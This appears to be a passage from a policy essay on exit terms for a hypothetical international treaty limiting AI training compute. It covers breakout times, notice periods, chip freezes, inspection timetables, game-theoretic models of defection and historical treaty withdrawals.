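The table covers only the training. C would also have to write the code, collect the data and put the finished model to use, but it could do much of the preparation during the notice period. It might already have a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips could take that model over the limit in seven hours by adding another 10²⁴ FLOP. The time needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the limit, is therefore a better measure of breakout time.

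Even a very fast run might not give C a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that briefly breaks the rules, hoping to do something decisive before the others can respond. If the others verified compliance almost in real time, the state might have only hours, and Aarne and Petrie do not find it particularly plausible at present that it would succeed in that time.

If C's chips unlock, nearly all of A and B's warning comes from the notice period. If C gave six months' notice and its million chips needed 29 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, A and B would have about seven months before C reached that total. They should use the notice period to write, test and sign a looser ruleset for their own chips, ready to take effect on the day C leaves, so that their slow procedures don't give C a head start.

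A freeze makes the length of the notice period less important, because C would first have to collect enough unsealed chips for the run. The period would then be mainly for finding out how many C already had. Six months is probably enough for that, but an unlock or a removal of chips by a major AI power would justify twelve.

Under a baseline ruleset that limited unapproved work to 16 H100s, C could not train a large model in any useful time. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s would take five years, or two if, as Scher and colleagues assume, it used a faster number format and made better use of the chips. They concede that letting large stocks of chips exist leaves less time to stop a state that breaks out. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

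### Why these times get shorter

Doubling a chip's speed halves every time in the table. The times also depend on the assumptions about an H100. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes a top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a lower-precision format, of which 55.2 per cent is used. On those figures, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days instead of 29. A baseline should limit clusters by their total speed, as the MIRI draft does with H100-equivalents, because a limit of 16 chips of any type would become looser with each new generation.

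Better algorithms have a similar effect, which chips cannot measure. According to the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train when C leaves would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ two years later, barely above the limit on C's frozen chips. Soon after, C could train it without breaking any seal.

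The baseline would weaken even more, because it is meant to be permanent. If the trend held for five years, 16 H100s could do in about a week what once took them five years. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the size of unrestricted clusters at roughly what malicious actors could obtain anyway, such as a few consumer chips. This is sensible, but the same cluster would still become more dangerous over time. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

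*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing computing power affects a pause in AI development. One country is six months ahead when both stop, and the other then secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, because both countries have kept adding chips. A system that detects cheating within ten months would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. If the two countries had equal computing power from the start, the one behind would catch up in 4.4 months.

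Gan's numbers are illustrative. They assume that computing power doubles every six months and that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. They also apply to secret cheating, whereas a departing state announces its plans. Still, a notice period that gives enough warning when the treaty is signed may be too short a few years later. Members should recalculate breakout times at regular reviews. Miotti's draft would hold these every year and the MIRI draft every three years. Annual reviews seem better suited to this rate of change. If members lengthen the notice period, the change should not apply to a state that has already given notice.

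### From notice to final certificate

The MIRI draft describes what C must have done by the end of the notice period but does not set out the steps. The timetable below assumes 12 months and adapts some of the draft's rules for members.

On day 0, C gives notice and states its reasons. The NPT requires such a statement, but the withdrawal article of the MIRI draft does not. The reasons may point to a remedy. If C objects to an amendment, A and B can offer to let it remain a member under the old limit. If C accuses A of cheating, the panel can investigate. From the same day, C should stop buying AI chips and move those it has only with inspectors' approval. The draft already requires members to announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

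C then has until day 30 to produce a complete inventory. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for a state's first register of its large clusters, but members must update it at least every 90 days, so a final version should not take long. The inventory should list unsealed chips separately, because C could use those as soon as it left. It must also include broken chips, which the draft counts as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Nobody may resell their parts without permission.

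Inspectors compare the inventory with factory and sales records, and some chips will probably be missing. By the arithmetic above, the number of missing unsealed chips must be below about 7,900 to keep C at least a year away from 10²⁶ FLOP. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum would be 79. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so a lower training limit requires a much more thorough search.

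Inspectors visit sites between day 30 and day 210, starting with the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar order for first registering chips. Countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. Inspectors check seals, test randomly chosen chips and talk to engineers. The draft also protects whistleblowers and provides for asylum, which would matter more in a country whose government was about to leave. Inspectors should return to a random sample of sites in the final month, since someone could open a chip after the first inspection.

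Meanwhile, C lists the large models it has trained and the computation used for each. The list should include unfinished models, since C could resume training them on unsealed chips. It would help A and B recognise a new model if C later released one. C should be allowed to keep the models it trained lawfully, because nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors could demand that C delete a model trained in breach of the limit, but A and B should assume that a copy survives.

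The Coalition Technical Body may also hold copies of some of C's models, since the MIRI draft lets it require copies of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. When C leaves, the Body should return or delete these copies and keep only a digital fingerprint of each model and its test results. C should likewise return or delete any confidential safety evaluations it received from A and B.

The chips are dealt with between day 210 and day 350. Under a freeze, this mostly means returning foreign-owned chips and buying or exchanging C's unsealed ones. If the treaty requires removal, C ships its large clusters abroad under supervision. Chips should be stored first, and none should be destroyed until the last few weeks, in case C changes its mind.

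On day 365, the inspectors issue a final certificate. The MIRI draft calls for them to certify that C "will be unable" to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. Algorithms improve so quickly that no inspector could honestly promise this would stay true for long. The certificate should instead record what the inspectors found on a particular date. For example, they might certify that they had accounted for all but 4,000 of C's chips, and that those 4,000 would need about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

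C should legally leave on that day even if the inspectors refuse to issue the certificate. Otherwise, A and B could keep C in the agreement by finding more sites to inspect. The message that puts C's chips into a freeze should also be sent on time, because it leaves their limit unchanged. But C should need the certificate to receive payment for surrendered chips, a supply of new chips for approved civilian work or, if the treaty provides for an unlock, the signed release.

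### If C stops cooperating

Suppose C bars the inspectors on day 120, after they have checked 700,000 of its million sealed chips. A and B would be wise to plan for the possibility that C has broken the seals on the other 300,000. Those chips would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 29 days for the full million. So even an unfinished inspection gives A and B a better idea of how long they have, provided C has not tampered with the checked chips since the inspectors saw them.

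C would still be a member on day 120, so this would be a breach. The MIRI draft's short deadlines for answering a complaint seem about right for this case. If C still refused, A and B could withhold the final certificate and everything that depends on it. If the panel found that C was likely to break out, they should also be able to bring forward the looser ruleset they had prepared. C's chips would keep their limit, whether or not they were frozen, unless C had broken the seals.

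The treaty could also pause the notice period on days without inspections. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a precedent. If a departing state is fighting a war when its 12 months run out, it remains bound by that treaty until it is no longer a party to the conflict. But pausing the notice period would do little to restrain a government that had already decided to ignore the treaty, and it would hold A and B to their own obligations for longer.

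A notice period can also lose its purpose when the parties accuse each other of violations. In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty and at the same time suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's violations. Russia suspended its participation in response. The treaty remained in force until August, but neither side was carrying it out.

Scher and colleagues point out that cooperating will help a departing state avoid Protective Actions, including military strikes. Their draft presumes that a state is trying to develop superintelligence whenever its AI development breaks the limits without authorisation. If C bars inspectors, it might be hiding a training run or it might suspect them of spying, so the refusal doesn't prove that such development is under way. The panel should have to consider the evidence before anyone treats the refusal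 as grounds for an attack.

### If C changes its mind

By default, the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. States have done this without much difficulty. The Gambia and South Africa both gave notice in late 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, and both revoked it early the next year, within the court's one-year notice period. South Africa did so after one of its courts ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave.

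In 2018, when the United Kingdom was preparing to leave the EU, the European Union's Court of Justice held that Britain could revoke its notice of withdrawal without the other members' consent as long as it had not yet left, but that the revocation had to be "unequivocal and unconditional". An AI treaty should adopt the same test, which would rule out a suspended notice like North Korea's.

The treaty could make C pay for the inspections each time it gives notice, to discourage it from doing so only as a bargaining move. But the treaty should not let A and B stop C from revoking its notice, because they might prefer to keep C out and take over its chips or market.

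C should therefore be able to revoke its notice of withdrawal until the last day. It would get back the chips in storage but could not demand replacements for any that inspectors had already certified as destroyed. A and B would also have to give up the looser ruleset they had signed. When they draft that ruleset, they should write it so that their chips install it only with proof that C has left or that the panel has authorised its early use.

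## How exit terms affect joining, staying and collapse

C will consider the exit terms before deciding whether to join. If leaving would unlock its chips, C could sign despite serious doubts, but A and B would get a promise that C could drop at six months' notice. If leaving would lock its chips down, the promise would be worth much more to A and B, but C might refuse to make it.

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes the same trade-off in ordinary treaties. Before a treaty takes effect, an easy way out attracts more members and can persuade them to accept deeper commitments. Afterwards, it tempts them to leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that would rather cooperate also hold back, because they can't count on the others. In an AI agreement, A might keep a reserve of unsealed chips in case C left, which would give C a reason to do the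 same.

Very strict exit terms can prevent an agreement altogether, or lead to widespread cheating if the rules later prove more burdensome than members expected. Helfer therefore does not conclude that leaving should be as hard as possible.

States will also disagree about how strict the terms should be. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines the concessions states make to reach agreement with a rising power, and treats withdrawal clauses as one way to set how hard it is to leave. A state that expects to be stronger in five years has reason to want an easy exit, because it could then renegotiate from a better position, while a state that expects to be weaker wants exit to be hard. The article also seeks to explain why weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. An AI agreement could develop this way too, starting with a staged unlock and putting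 a freeze only on chips made after the first few years, so that C's existing chips kept the setting C had accepted.

### How often states leave treaties

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member, which suggests that when a treaty turns out badly, several states tend to leave it. Older treaties had lost members more often, with 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 having lost at least one.

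These figures are of little use for predicting how often a state would leave an agreement that limited its AI development. Many of the withdrawals were routine, such as leaving an old treaty to join its replacement. Helfer also excluded treaties without an exit clause, so we can't tell from his count whether omitting the clause keeps members from leaving. His count also excludes threats to withdraw. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel to change the rules on airlines' liability, and revoked the notice once it got what it wanted.

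*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) considers withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. Finke compared his four-month notice period with 86 agreements from that study. Helfer found that the great majority of the withdrawal clauses in the standard handbooks don't require a state to give a reason. A typical treaty thus makes a departing state wait, but doesn't require it to justify its decision or give anything up. By that standard, even a freeze would be an unusually heavy exit term.

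The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, comes closer to a freeze. When a state withdraws, the treaty keeps protecting existing investments for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, but a British oil company sued it under the treaty the following year. Even so, France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, followed by several other countries and the European Union. EU governments have also agreed that the 20-year rule has no effect among themselves. A and B could not count on a freeze to prevent departures either, although C could not cancel the freeze merely by agreeing with other states that had left.

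Leaving a treaty can harm the departing state even when the treaty imposes no penalty. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt finds that members of a treaty later ratify fewer agreements with a state that has left it. He attributes this to damaged relations with those members, not just a general reputation for unreliability. C would therefore risk more by leaving if it also depended on A and B for trade or defence.

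### What the right to leave is worth

A simple example shows how the exit setting affects both sides. Suppose that C, when it joins, sees a 0.2 probability that it will later want to leave. Leaving would then gain it 50 units of value, minus a loss *L* from the exit setting. C would leave only if the gain exceeded the loss, so when it joins, the option to leave is worth

0.2 × max(50 − *L*, 0).

This comes to 10 if *L* is 0, 4 if *L* is 30, and nothing if *L* is 60.

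Suppose A and B would lose 80 if C left and its chips unlocked, but only 15 if the chips stayed frozen, because A and B would then have time to respond.

| Exit setting | C's loss from leaving (*L*) | Value of the option to C | Expected harm to A and B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0 | 10 | 0.2 × 80 = 16 | −6 |
| Freeze | 30 | 4 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | +1 |
| Lock down | 60 | 0 | 0, because C stays | 0 |

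The freeze has a slightly better balance than the lock-down only because of the numbers chosen. If A and B lost more than 20 from C's departure under a freeze, the lock-down's balance would be better. The example also treats one unit of value to C as equal to one unit to A or B, which none of the three governments would accept.

Still, it shows that a penalty can make everyone worse off. Suppose C's chips unlock but C loses other benefits worth 30. C still leaves, since it has a net gain of 20, and A and B still suffer the full harm of 80. The balance falls to 4 − 16 = −12, which is worse than with no penalty. A penalty is useful only if it is large enough to keep C in, protects the others when C leaves, or compensates them.

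Cheating sets an upper limit on *L*. If C could secretly break its chips' seals at an expected cost of 35, including the risk of being caught, it would gain 15 by cheating. Under the freeze it would gain 20 by leaving openly, so it would give notice. Under the lock-down it would lose 10 by leaving, so it would cheat instead, and A and B would get no warning. Very strict terms can therefore produce the violations that Helfer describes. Drafters who want a higher exit cost need stronger seals and better inspections first.

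The option is also worth more to C if C is more likely to use it. If C privately thought the probability was 0.6 instead of 0.2, the right to an unlock would be worth 30 to C. The state that bargains hardest for an easy exit may therefore be the one most likely to leave. But C could have an innocent reason, such as a parliament that refuses permanent commitments, so A and B should ask about its reasons before concluding this.

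### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when a state would secretly break an agreement. In the game, two rival blocs have agreed to restrain their AI development. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the rules too, and both race until one side wins or the race ends in catastrophe.

The model gives the value of a working agreement as 1. Winning the race is worth *U(W)*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. *P(doom)* is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe. *P(W|D)* is the probability that the first side to defect wins, provided that no catastrophe occurs. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

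*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Cheating then makes sense only if a state believes its chance of winning by cheating, *P(W|D)*, is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent.

They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect the risk without coordination to be higher, because that estimate allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate. The figure of 1.5 for *U(W)* is a compromise, because a state that valued each additional share of the world's resources equally might put it anywhere from 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would put it near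 1.

The result depends heavily on that choice. If winning is worth 2 and the risk stays at 10 per cent, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie also give a condition under which nobody would cheat even if sure to win the race, but one step in it is wrong. They say that this holds if *P(doom)* is greater than 1/*U(W)*. Since *P(W|D)* cannot exceed 1, the condition that follows from their inequality is

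*P(doom)* > 1 − 1/*U(W)*.

When *U(W)* is 1.5, the required risk is therefore one-third. The printed condition gives two-thirds, which is stricter than necessary. The two versions give the same result when *U(W)* is 2, and above that the printed one is too lax. If winning is worth 4, the agreement is stable under the printed condition whenever the risk exceeds 25 per cent, but the correct figure is 75 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, a state with only an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from cheating, which is more than the agreement is worth. The error does not affect the threshold of 0.74.

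The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, a weakness Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most governments would probably prefer losing to catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68, so cheating becomes somewhat more tempting.

The game has a second stable outcome, in which each side races because it expects the other to. Suppose *P(W|D)*, the first defector's chance of winning, is 0.65. Using the other values from the main example, a bloc's expected payoff is about 0.88 if it defects first, 0.47 if its rival does, and 0.68 if both defect at once with equal chances of winning. It will stay only if it thinks the probability that its rival is about to defect is below 38 per cent. The agreement can survive a good deal of mistrust when defecting first brings little advantage. If *P(W|D)* were only 0.55, a bloc would stay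 until it put the probability of its rival defecting at 79 per cent.

### Applying the model to lawful withdrawal

The model covers covert defection, in which a state gains its lead before anyone notices. The same inequality can describe an announced withdrawal only with further assumptions.

The model applies to C's departure only if leaving restarts the race, which may not happen if C leaves over money or if A and B prefer to keep their limit. *P(W|D)* must also stand for C's chance of winning after an announced exit. That chance depends on the notice period, the exit setting and whether the others may loosen their own rules. The model has only two sides, so A and B must act as one. Any penalty for leaving must be subtracted from C's expected gain.

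On these assumptions, a general release between equally matched sides gives C about an even chance of winning. With the values from the main example, C would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, and would stay. If only C's chips unlocked, and this raised its chance to 0.8, it would expect 1.08 and leave. A freeze would probably lower its chance to below one-half, at least until it could get enough unsealed chips.

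The agreement may also become less valuable to C over time. If C loses a vote on a new rule and the agreement is then worth only 0.8 to it, the threshold for *P(W|D)* drops from 0.74 to 0.59. A rule fork could help, because C would keep more of what it joined for. Drafters should consider the amendment rules and the exit terms together, because a treaty that lets a majority impose new limits needs stricter exit terms to keep the same members.

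Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to joining. A bloc well ahead might have an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement. In the main example, the expected value of racing would be 1.08 for that bloc, so it would not join an equal agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was more than about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to it above 1.08, such as a share of new technology or a slightly higher limit. The other side could also offer an easier exit, but it would then give up some of the protection it wanted.

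### Binding rules or verification

This model implies that verification would probably be more stable than binding rules, which is also Aarne and Petrie's view. Verification keeps *P(W|D)* close to one-half because the other side can respond at once, but a secret way around the seals would raise that probability.

Suppose the first defector's chance of winning is 0.55 under verification and 0.9 under a ruleset whose seals it has secretly broken. In the main example, defecting is then worth about 0.74 under verification and 1.22 under the ruleset. By this measure verification is better, because under it no state would want to break the agreement.

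But this assumes that the states' motives stay the same. Governments change every few years, and their views of AI could change faster. A new government in C might value winning at 2.5 instead of 1.5. Under verification, it would then expect 1.24 from defecting and could start a forbidden training run that day. Under a binding ruleset, it would first have to break the seals or build up a stock of other chips.

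The choice between a binding ruleset and verification therefore depends on whether C is more likely to break the seals or to change its motives. If the chance that C finds a flaw it can exploit on many chips is 5 per cent over the life of the agreement, and the chance that its motives change this much is 10 per cent, the binding ruleset fails half as often as verification. If the chances are reversed, verification fails half as often. Nobody can make a good estimate of either chance before the chips exist.

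How each kind of agreement fails also matters. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the danger of a sudden race after verification collapses makes both sides more reluctant to start one, so the agreement is more stable. If *P(doom)* rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the threshold for *P(W|D)* rises from 0.74 to 0.95. This offers little protection if a government underestimates the risk or acts in a panic. A binding ruleset is more likely to fail on one side only, which could tempt the states still bound by it to take drastic action.

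A rapid release for the victims of cheating would remove much of this disadvantage, because it would shorten C's head start and lower *P(W|D)*. A binding ruleset with such a release seems the better choice once the seals have withstood serious testing. Until then, states would do better to rely mainly on verification, unless they believe that even a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone would then be unstable and dangerous.

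### Whether one departure leads to others

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when other members had already left. Rising nationalism explained little. It is hard to tell from such data whether one departure caused the next or both had the same cause.

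The recent withdrawals from the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, illustrate the difficulty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, which borders all four states and never joined the convention. Finland, which also borders Russia, announced a similar plan two weeks later. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

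The joint announcement gave each government political cover and may have made Finland's decision easier, but the main cause of the exits was an outside threat that all five shared. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay, and the convention still had about 160 members after the five had left. Group exits may therefore not spread beyond the members that share a threat. For an AI agreement, the equivalent threat would be a non-member with a growing stock of chips, and the members it threatens most might leave together. A rule that lets all members raise their limit in response would address the cause of such an exit, whereas stricter exit terms would only make leaving harder.

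The convention's exit terms did little to slow the five states. A state that leaves must give six months' notice and, as Helfer notes, a full explanation of its reasons. A shortage of mines was a bigger obstacle. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines as members, so they regained the right to use mines before they had many to use. A treaty that required members to scrap their unsealed chips would delay departing states in a similar way.

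Ukraine, by contrast, was fighting Russia's invasion, and the convention, like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, keeps a departing state bound until any war it is fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing. Several members objected that the convention did not allow this. The strict rule failed to keep Ukraine to its obligations and led to a dispute about its status. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal when a government most wanted to leave could lead to a similar dispute.

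A large member can also leave without others following. The United States has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change, and according to Finke no other party has used the exit clause. But members that stay do not always do what they agreed to. He also reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

Neither treaty is a close match for an AI agreement. Estonia's mines don't threaten Latvia, and American emissions harm other countries only gradually. If C left an AI agreement and trained a much more powerful model, A and B could be in danger within months because they had kept to the rules. They would therefore be under more pressure to follow C out than the members of either treaty are when one leaves.

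Suppose A has 35 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10. Non-members have the rest. Each member will stay only while the agreement covers enough of the total: D wants at least 75 per cent, B 65 and A 50. When C leaves, coverage drops from 90 to 70 per cent, so D leaves too. Coverage then falls to 60 per cent, and B leaves. A is left alone with 35 per cent and has no reason to stay. If D had accepted 70 per cent, no other member would have left after C.

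A freeze could prevent the collapse from starting, because D would have no reason to count C's chips as unrestricted. The danger would return as C acquired unsealed chips, but A, B and D would have time to agree on a response, which they would not have after an immediate unlock.

Treaties often set a minimum membership for entry into force, and Helfer notes that they can also end automatically if membership falls below a certain level. Automatic termination protects the remaining members from bearing the burden alone. But in the example, a rule ending the agreement below 75 per cent would let C end it on its own, even if A and B were willing to continue. A conference to decide whether to continue would be safer.

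### Whether a chip-supply coalition could survive departures

C's reasons to stay also depend on which benefits it would lose. Helfer distinguishes between treaties whose benefits members can keep to themselves, such as lower tariffs, and those whose benefits reach everyone, such as a cleaner atmosphere. A state that leaves the second kind of treaty can still benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident is a benefit that reaches everyone. If A and B kept limiting their training runs after C left, C would also be safer from accidents in A and B.

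Members can withhold advanced chips from a state that leaves. A and B could therefore offer generous legal exit terms and still give C a strong reason to stay, as long as the coalition of suppliers stays together.

Making an advanced chip requires several stages, some of which only a few companies can perform. TSMC dominates fabrication, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns, and two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the fast memory used with the processors. A coalition can therefore deny chips to C by controlling just one stage that C cannot replace, but it needs access to every stage to supply its own members.

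Suppose N, the only country that makes the printing machines, leaves along with C. The two still cannot make advanced chips if A and B control the design software and the factories, so A and B can keep denying chips to C. But A and B can't buy new machines for their own factories, and their existing machines need spare parts and servicing from N. If the shortage lasts, membership will bring A and B fewer chips, and they will have less reason to stay. The coalition might survive losing several states that only buy chips, but not losing a state like N.

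Before the agreement begins, drafters should ask who could perform each essential stage of production if a particular member left, and how long the departing states would take to replace what they had lost. If replacement would take C ten years, its existing chips will be obsolete long before it has new ones, whereas if it would take two, C can rely on its existing chips until then. Spreading production across blocs, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would make it harder for C to leave, but it would also increase the number of states whose departure could stop production for everyone.

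A member can also undermine the coalition without leaving. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, companies from two member countries, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. An order from C for 100,000 advanced chips would be worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so some suppliers would be tempted to sell. The coalition would have to track each chip to its buyer and compensate members that lost a large share of their sales.

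The coalition does not need to include every state. Finke assumes an agreement among China and the members of NATO, with some weaker AI states outside it. This could work as long as the outsiders cannot obtain enough chips for a run above the limit. The treaty could therefore enter into force only once it has been ratified by every irreplaceable supplier and by states that together hold, say, 90 per cent of frontier computing power. Requiring a set number of members would be less useful, because a hundred states with few chips would add little protection.

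Helfer describes a stricter model for a very small group. The convention to protect the Caspian Sea could take effect only after all five states on its shores had ratified it, and the drafters removed a clause that would have let any of them leave. A few chip-producing states could apply the same two terms to their promise not to supply non-members, while states that only buy chips would keep a right to withdraw. The producers would need to trust one another a good deal to accept this, and a producer could still break its promise.

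States that leave may also organise among themselves. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992, set up a rival commission with other countries that favoured whaling, and rejoined in 2002. C could look for other departing states that had the factories or machines it lacked. A and B could make this less attractive by stating in advance how a former member could return. It would declare any unsealed chips and submit to inspection, and would then regain its vote and its supply of new chips.
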